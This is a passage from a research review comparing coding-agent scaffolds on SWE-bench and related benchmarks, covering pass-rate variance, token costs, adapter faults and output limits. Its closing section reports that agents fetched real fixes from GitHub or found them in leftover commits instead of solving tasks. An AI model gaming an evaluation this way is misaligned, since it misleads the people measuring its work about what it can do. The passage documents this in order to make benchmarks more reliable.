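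The most serious rival explanation is that Mistral's models may work better with typed tools in general, whichever scaffold provides them. Devstral also did fairly well in OpenCode, which has typed tools for reading and editing files, solving 44 tasks. Fan and colleagues found that a larger Mistral model lost 23 points on SWE-bench Verified when it had only a shell. But Devstral solved only 31 tasks in SWE-agent, which also has an editing tool, so a need for typed tools cannot fully explain the results either. The most likely explanation is a mixture of experience with OpenHands and weakness at using a shell.

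Qwen3-Coder-Next also scored low in the same study, solving 22 tasks in SWE-agent. Its training included SWE-agent trajectories, so unfamiliarity with the scaffold clearly doesn't explain the score. The settings are a more likely cause.

Habits unrelated to tool format can also matter. In *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three models repeatedly rewrite their own scaffolds for eight programming languages. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved in every language except Python, while GPT-5-mini gained little in any. The new rules mostly prevented avoidable mistakes, such as submitting code that does not compile or editing a test file, which can stop the grader from adding the hidden tests and cause even a correct fix to fail. GPT-5-mini rarely made these mistakes, so the rules had little to fix. But each model wrote its own rules, and GPT-5-mini may just have been worse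 at writing them.

### Separating fit from general ability

If a model becomes a better programmer, it should improve in every scaffold and also without one. The Django experiment by Shibaev and colleagues comes close to testing this. Training on agent trajectories raised a 32B model's pass rate by 31.0 points in a ten-step SWE-agent loop but by only 2.5 points in direct generation, so nearly all of the visible gain was in using the loop.

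A fuller test would train two copies of one model on the same tasks, using equal amounts of data but a different scaffold for each. Researchers would then run both copies and the original model in the two training scaffolds, in a third that neither copy had seen, and in direct generation with the relevant file in the prompt. If a copy outperformed the original in the third scaffold and in direct generation, that would be evidence of greater ability. Any extra improvement in the copy's own training scaffold would measure its fit to that scaffold.

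Researchers should check the logs first, because a parser that rejects every call makes both quantities meaningless. They should report the share of replies that contained a readable action. Where that share is low, they should repair the format and rerun that pairing of model and scaffold. If the score recovers without further training, the model already had the ability.

Changing one feature at a time would show which features make a scaffold suit a model. A researcher could rename the tools in OpenHands and reword its error messages without changing what the tools do. Scores would fall only for models that had memorised the names instead of reading the declarations. Changing Codex CLI's stopping rule to explicit submission would show how much of Nemotron's low score there comes from runs that ended before the model had done anything.

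## With the strong models of 2026, does the scaffold change the pass rate or mainly the cost?

The scaffold mainly changes the cost, provided that the scaffolds compared are established coding agents and the model works properly in each. In the most careful test so far, replacing one scaffold with another usually moved the pass rate by less than five percentage points, while the cost per attempt differed by anything from 3% to a factor of four. A few pairings showed much larger differences in pass rate, and studies with weaker models or less suitable scaffolds also find larger gaps.

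### Seven models in three scaffolds

Most comparisons run each pairing of model and scaffold once, so they cannot separate the scaffold's effect from ordinary variation between runs. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compares the differences between scaffolds with the differences between reruns. Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, with up to 300 steps per task. Unlike mini-SWE-agent, Claude Code and OpenCode have typed file tools and long system prompts, and they shorten the history automatically.

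The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, excluding eight whose tests need the web. The hard set is the 45 tasks that annotators expected to take a developer at least an hour. The other 447 form a larger set that can reveal smaller differences. All seven models attempted the hard set, and the table shows how many of its tasks each pairing solved in each run. Two runs have fewer than 45 tasks because infrastructure faults removed a few attempts.

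| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 11 | 15, 13 | 11, 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 14 of 44 | 17, 18 | 19 of 43, 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19 | 22 | 21, 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18, 18 | 20, 18 | 22, 19 |
| HY4-Preview | 21, 24 | 26, 24 | 23, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27, 27 | 21, 20 | 24, 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 |

Each scaffold has the highest average with two of the models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tie on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Averaged over all seven models, no two scaffolds differ by more than 1.5 points, and the 95% confidence intervals for these differences all include zero. But every scaffold solves 23 to 27 more tasks with the strongest model than with the weakest.

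The reruns also show that a single run can easily be misleading. With HY4-Preview, mini-SWE-agent solved five more tasks than OpenCode in the first run, but all three scaffolds solved 24 in the second.

### Does a change of scaffold alter more than a rerun?

Liu and Han compared pairs of runs on the same tasks and measured the share of tasks that passed in one run and failed in the other. On the hard set, the median share was 13% for a rerun with the same model and scaffold, also 13% when the scaffold changed, and 26% when the model changed.

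Some disagreement between reruns is unavoidable. If a task passes with probability $p$, two independent attempts disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. This is zero for a task the model always or never solves, and one half for a coin toss, where $p$ is 50%. A disagreement rate of 13% would result if about a quarter of the tasks were coin tosses and the rest had certain outcomes.

Equal rates of disagreement do not prove that two scaffolds are equally good, because the rate counts the tasks where outcomes differ without recording which scaffold passed them. In a typical comparison, outcomes differ on about six of the 45 tasks. If the same scaffold passed all six, its pass rate would be 13 percentage points higher.

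Liu and Han therefore checked whether each scaffold consistently does better on the same tasks. With the two Qwen models, they found 12 cases in which exactly one of two scaffolds solved a task in both the first and the second run. The same scaffold solved it both times in five cases, and the successful scaffold changed in seven. When they compared the two Qwen models inside one scaffold, the same model succeeded both times in 10 of 15 cases. Neither split is significant, so this is only a hint that models, unlike scaffolds, have particular tasks on which they reliably do better.

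Changing the scaffold also has little effect on which files are edited. On a scale from 0 to 1, the edited files overlap by an average of 0.80 when the same setup is rerun on a task and 0.79 when two different scaffolds attempt it. With two different models the overlap is 0.74, a small but detectable drop.

### A tighter bound on the larger set

Forty-five tasks are too few to compare two scaffolds on one model. With the paired test described at the start, a true difference of 13 points would reach significance only about half the time. On the larger set, Liu and Han had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about five points. The table gives the pass rates of the four models they ran on that set.

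| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66.6% | 71.5%, 70.3% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.1% | 79.3% | 78.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.9%, 84.3% | 82.7%, 80.9% | 82.7%, 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) | 93.4% | 93.1% | 95.1% |

A difference that isn't significant may still be real, but the confidence intervals show how large it could be. In eight of the twelve comparisons, the whole 90% confidence interval lies within five points of zero. The other four all involve OpenCode with a Qwen model. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, which have the longest and shortest system prompts of the three scaffolds, differ by an average of 0.2 points across the four models, with an interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

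DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ran twice in each of the three scaffolds. In the first run, the pass rates were within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, OpenCode was 3.4 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent, a significant difference even after correction for multiple comparisons. The second run alone would have suggested a scaffold effect, but over both runs OpenCode's lead was 1.8 points and not significant.

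With Claude Opus 5.5, all three scaffolds solved the same 358 of the 391 tasks in the larger set and failed the same 15, so their results differed on only 18. Claude Code's lead of about two points on this set might be chance, and it had no lead on the hard set, where there was more room for a difference. But Opus solved more than 80% of the tasks even on the hard set, and harder tasks could still reveal differences between scaffolds, as ProgramBench did with other strong models.

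Liu and Han also tried two benchmarks outside software repair, both with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, the 90% intervals rule out any difference between scaffolds of more than two points. On 150 data-analysis questions, Claude Code came first in one run and last in the next.

### Two exceptions that point in opposite directions

With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two scaffolds. Much of this gap seems to come from how it handles long responses. OpenCode limited each response to about 32,000 tokens, including the model's reasoning, and did not prompt the model to continue when it reached the limit. Thirty-four attempts ended this way; 33 failed, and 32 left the repository unchanged. Claude Code's limit cut off a response in 52 attempts, but it prompted the model to continue, and only one of those attempts ended at the cutoff.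 In mini-SWE-agent, the model never wrote a response long enough for a limit to matter.

Excluding tasks where an attempt hit a limit or was lost to a fault roughly halves OpenCode's deficit. A direct test of the explanation was less conclusive. On the 73 tasks where OpenCode had hit its limit in any early run, raising the limit to 131,000 tokens increased successes from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts (p = 0.076). Adding Claude Code's prompt to continue raised the pass rate on 41 affected tasks from 58.5% to 63.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

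OpenCode had failed all 41 of these tasks the first time, but it solved 58.5% of them on a rerun with nothing changed. Whether the model writes an overlong response varies from run to run, so bad luck may have enlarged the original deficit.

With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard set, OpenCode was the best scaffold. It solved 27 tasks in both runs, 14 points more than mini-SWE-agent. With the same model on the larger set, its lead was under two points. The 14-point gap is the largest of the 21 comparisons on the hard set, and the largest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. Still, OpenCode's results relative to Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent varied across the seven models more than chance would explain (p = 0.013 and 0.019 respectively, uncorrected for multiple comparisons).

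A model setting can also help one scaffold and not another. Turning off Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's thinking mode lowered its pass rate on the hard set by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent. In the other two scaffolds, turning it off raised the pass rate slightly, but the gains were well within chance variation.

### How much of the variation belongs to the scaffold?

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports a similar experiment with three open-weight models on 642 tasks, using mini-swe-agent, Pi and OpenCode. GLM-5.3 scored between 95.6% and 96.6%, and Kimi K3 between 96.0% and 97.7%. Inkling, the weakest of the three, scored 84.1% in Pi, 89.9% in mini-swe-agent and 91.6% in OpenCode. The gap between Inkling's score in Pi and its scores in the other two scaffolds is far too large to be due to chance.

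In the breakdown of variance given earlier, the task accounted for 31.7%, the model for 2.65%, the scaffold for 0.29% and particular pairings of model and scaffold for another 0.36%. These shares understate the importance of both the model and the scaffold. The models' average pass rates differ by up to 8.5 points, but the model's share is small because whether a single attempt passes depends so much on the task and on chance. Variance also grows with the square of a difference, so the scaffolds, whose averages differ by up to 3 points, about a third as much as the models', account for about a ninth as much variance.

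Excluding the variation between tasks and between repeated runs gives a fairer comparison of model and scaffold. The model accounts for about 80% of the remaining variation, the scaffold for 9% and the pairing of the two for 11%.

*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) found similar shares using public leaderboards. Its statistical model splits each agent's ability into parts for the language model, the scaffold and the pairing of the two. On all 166 usable entries for SWE-bench Verified, the scaffold's share is 38%, but this figure is unreliable because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold. Among the 35 entries where models and scaffolds overlap enough to separate their effects, the shares are 81% for the model, 14% for the scaffold and 5% for the pairing. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has more overlap, the shares are 88%, 8% and 4%.

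The estimate for the 35 entries is rough, with an interval for the scaffold's share from 2% to 39%. Teams also choose their own models and settings for a leaderboard, so the shares do not measure the effect of changing only the scaffold. Bulut also found two entries whose task files contradict their reported scores. One has a reported pass rate of 69.6%, but its task files mark every task as failed. Including these two entries would have made the variance due to pairings more than five times as large.

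Some recent tests find larger differences. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tests agents on 58 chains of successive coding requests. Four models each ran in mini-swe-agent and in three larger scaffolds, Codex CLI, the OpenHands SDK and Pi. None of the larger scaffolds raised any model's pass rate over mini-swe-agent, and in five of the twelve comparisons the interval for the change in pass rate lies entirely below zero. Kimi K3 completed only 30 of the 58 chains in mini-swe-agent, so it had plenty of room to improve. The size of each difference is uncertain because each pairing of model and scaffold had one attempt, but the results don't support the idea that long tasks need an elaborate scaffold.

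### What the scaffold does to the cost

Liu and Han calculated the cost of each attempt from its token counts and the provider's list prices. The table gives the average cost per attempt. Where a cell has two numbers, they are from the first and second runs.

| Model and tasks | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash, hard set (yuan) | 0.56, 0.52 | 0.97, 1.06 | 1.81, 2.09 | 3.2, 4.0 |
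| HY4-Preview, hard set (yuan) | 2.41, 1.63 | 4.13, 3.20 | 2.86, 2.42 | 1.7, 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, hard set (yuan) | 0.66 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, hard set (yuan) | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, larger set (yuan) | 0.147 | 0.148 | 0.143 | 1.03 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, hard set (US dollars) | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 1.08 |

No scaffold is always the cheapest. But the larger differences in cost kept the same order when Liu and Han reran GLM-5.3-Flash and HY4-Preview, while most of the differences in pass rate did not. With GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. Claude Code succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode in 36, a difference that could be due to chance.

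Token use in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* also depends on the pairing of model and scaffold. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, while GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million in all three scaffolds.

### Why a lighter scaffold can use more tokens

Because each step resends the whole history, the number of steps can matter more than the size of the scaffold's prompt. Let $P$ be the size of the preamble, which consists of the system prompt and the tool declarations, and let $g$ be the number of tokens that each step adds to the history. Step $k$ then sends $P+(k-1)g$ tokens, and the total input over $N$ steps is

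$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}\bigl(P+(k-1)g\bigr) = NP + \frac{gN(N-1)}{2}$$

The formula leaves out the task description, which is the same in every scaffold, and applies only if the scaffold never shortens the history. The cost of the preamble grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the cost of the history grows roughly with the square of that number.

Claude Code's preamble is about 16,600 tokens long, and mini-SWE-agent's is about 800. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the hard set, Claude Code averaged 104 steps and mini-SWE-agent averaged 141. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens in both.

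| Scaffold | Preamble, $NP$ | History, $gN(N-1)/2$ | Total input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1,726,400 | 5,356,000 | 7,082,400 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 112,800 | 9,870,000 | 9,982,800 |

mini-SWE-agent saves 1.6 million tokens on the preamble, but its 37 extra steps add 4.5 million tokens of history. Its total is 41% higher. Under these assumptions it would use fewer tokens than Claude Code only if it finished in 118 steps or fewer.

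Measured growth was about 1,308 tokens per step in Claude Code and 1,037 in mini-SWE-agent. With those values, the totals are 8.7 million and 10.3 million tokens, so mini-SWE-agent, the lighter scaffold, still uses nearly a fifth more.

Yet the two cost almost the same, at 0.98 and 1.02 yuan per attempt. Nearly all the input in a long run repeats the previous step, and DeepSeek charges only 3.3% of the full price for cached input. At that rate, the 7.1 million input tokens in the example cost no more than about 350,000 uncached ones.

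With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code took slightly more steps than mini-SWE-agent (88 versus 80) but sent about 75,000 tokens per step, compared with mini-SWE-agent's 46,000. Its preamble was larger, and Liu and Han infer from the token counts that it also resent the model's earlier reasoning with each step. OpenCode sent 35,000 tokens per step and took 55 steps. Long histories are also more expensive with this model because its provider charges 28.7% of the full price for cached input.

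Default settings can matter as much as the preamble. With Claude Opus 5, a September 2025 release of Claude Code solved 34 of the 45 hard tasks at 44% of the current version's cost, while the current version solved 35 or 36. The older release does not turn on extended thinking by default.

### A 40-fold difference that is probably too large

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) report a much larger difference in token use. They ran two models in Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a larger relative of Terminal-Bench. The table gives the published pass rates, the number of solved tasks in their separate breakdown of outcomes, and the tokens used per solved task.

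| Scaffold and model | Pass rate | Solved, of 50 | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goose, Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48% | 23 | 28,142 |
| OpenHands-SDK, Qwen 3.6 Plus | 50% | 25 | 841,201 |
| OpenCode, Qwen 3.6 Plus | 50% | 25 | 1,147,740 |
| Goose, MiniMax M2.5 | 38% | 17 | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK, MiniMax M2.5 | 46% | 21 | 843,286 |
| OpenCode, MiniMax M2.5 | 46% | 22 | 1,546,977 |

The pass rates differ by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, and with 50 tasks and one run each, none of the gaps is clearly larger than chance could produce. The pass rates also don't quite match the solved counts in the breakdown. For example, a rate of 38% means 19 tasks, but the breakdown lists 17. This is probably because Vats and Golev sorted attempts by software errors before checking for success. An attempt that solved the task and then timed out would count as a timeout in the breakdown but as a success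 in the pass rate.

OpenCode's token count is about 40 times Goose's with both models, although the two took similar numbers of steps. The formula suggests that Goose's count is incomplete. With Qwen, Goose's figure works out to about 13,500 tokens per attempt over an average of 18 steps. Even with no preamble, each step could then have added only about 88 tokens to the history. This is hardly possible for an agent that reads files and command output, and Goose's prompt also contained four working guides and a file listing. Its total may leave out the input that Goose resends at each step.

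Vats and Golev took Goose's token total from a different kind of record than those of OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, and they name differences in token accounting as one possible cause of the gap. OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK report tokens in the same way, and their totals differ by a factor of 1.4 with Qwen and 1.8 with MiniMax, in line with the costs Liu and Han found.

### Where scaffolds differ more

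*Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared seven scaffolds on 350 GitHub issues in eight language groups. Most are general-purpose assistants that can also edit code. Each pairing of scaffold and model ran three times, so the averages are fairly stable. The table gives the average pass rate, with the cost of all 350 tasks in brackets.

| Scaffold | GLM 5.1 | Qwen 3.6-flash | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
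|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | 73.1% ($389) | 62.8% ($104) | 81.7% ($36) |
| OpenClaw | 71.2% ($338) | 60.9% ($87) | 79.8% ($50) |
| ZeroClaw | 69.7% ($391) | 58.3% ($69) | 76.1% ($99) |
| DeepSeek Harness | 69.1% ($513) | 56.8% ($91) | 76.5% ($41) |
| nanobot | 68.7% ($525) | 52.5% ($175) | 79.6% ($78) |
| Meta-Harness | 65.7% ($190) | 45.1% ($49) | 74.9% ($13) |
| GenericAgent | 62.9% ($86) | 38.5% ($39) | 71.5% ($12) |

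The best and worst scaffolds are 10.2 points apart with both GLM 5.1 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and 24.3 points apart with Qwen 3.6-flash. Hermes Agent leads with all three models, whereas no scaffold led with every model in the test by Liu and Han.

Much of this spread comes from GenericAgent, which has the lowest pass rate with every model, and Meta-Harness, a version of GenericAgent that a model rewrote after seeing results on these same 350 tasks. Without these two, the gaps shrink to 4.4, 10.3 and 5.6 points. GenericAgent is also the cheapest by far. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it cost about 5 cents per solved task, compared with 13 cents for Hermes Agent, but its pass rate was 10 points lower.

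### Why the studies disagree

The scaffold tends to matter more with weaker models. The 24-point gap was for Qwen 3.6-flash, the weakest of the three models in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, and the only large gap in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* was for Inkling. Zhao and colleagues tested lightweight models and found that one model's scores varied by 44 points across six scaffolds. A model trained in one scaffold can also perform much worse in another.

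But a fairly capable model can fail in a particular scaffold too. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang and colleagues used the same 45 hard tasks as Liu and Han and found that Kimi K2.7's pass rate ranged from 10.6% to 48.9% across scaffolds. The two studies disagree because they tested different pairings of model and scaffold. Kimi K2.7 and Codex CLI, the scaffold where it scored lowest, appear only in Zhang and colleagues' study. The way the two teams ran the tasks probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because the one pairing they share, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in OpenCode, scored 22.2% in one study and 24.4% in the other.

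A benchmark needs extra code, called an adapter, to start a scaffold and collect its answer. Zheng and colleagues tested OpenClaw with a minimal adapter and a full one, using GLM 5.1 both times. With the minimal adapter, the model had to write its changes as a patch, and 69.1% of the patches could not be applied because of errors such as wrong line numbers. With the full adapter, the model edited the files and the benchmark software produced the patch. The pass rate was 19.3% with the minimal adapter and 71.2% with the full one. Liu and Han cite slightly different figures for this test, 19.1% and 73.4%.

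Smaller faults of this kind are easy to miss. OpenCode downloads its file-search program when it first needs it, which fails without a network. Liu and Han found that, with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, OpenCode solved five fewer of the 45 hard tasks when it relied on this download than when the program was already installed. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Pi and OpenCode brought their own copy of Node, which runs JavaScript, and 13 attempts failed because the agent had rebuilt a component that the grader's version of Node could not load.

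Liu and Han cite an experiment in which ten reruns of one pairing on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points, which is more than many published gains. This variation between single runs cannot explain the gaps in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, however, because each of its pairings ran three times on 350 tasks.

A limit on output tokens can create a difference in pass rate between scaffolds that would otherwise score the same. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the first runs of all three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other on the larger set. Liu and Han then rescored these runs, counting every attempt that wrote more than about 7,900 output tokens as a failure. The pass rate fell to 53.5% in Claude Code, 49.2% in OpenCode and 33.7% in mini-SWE-agent, which writes the most. The agents did not know about this limit and could not save tokens to stay under it, so a real limit might lower the pass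 rates less.

Some unequal limits barely affect the pass rate. With Qwen3.8-27B on the hard set, OpenCode originally had 96 minutes per task and Claude Code had ten hours. When OpenCode also got ten hours, it succeeded in 32 of 89 attempts instead of 31. Vats and Golev limited Goose and OpenHands-SDK to 40 steps but could not limit OpenCode, which exceeded 40 steps in 12% to 29% of its attempts.

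### Agents that look up the answer

Network access can distort results more than any of these. Liu and Han's early runs gave agents web access. An audit of 439 attempts by the DeepSeek and Qwen models found that 312 (71%) had fetched the real fix from GitHub. Among graded attempts, 96% of those that fetched the fix passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network, although the two groups may have involved different tasks. Claude models fetched the fix in only 4 of 445 attempts, so open access would also have biased a comparison between models. Liu and Han discarded all the results from these runs and blocked the network.

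*SWE-Bench Pro V2* describes a frontier model that copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of these tasks. In a comparison of scaffolds, such copying would favor whichever scaffold made it easiest, for example by offering a tool for reading web pages.

An agent can also find the answer on its own disk. Zheng and colleagues found that the repositories for the non-Python tasks still contained later commits, including the fixes, which an agent could find by searching for the pull request number. After they removed these commits, none of the eight models they tested in OpenClaw scored higher than before. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8 points, Kimi K2.6 lost 5 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.
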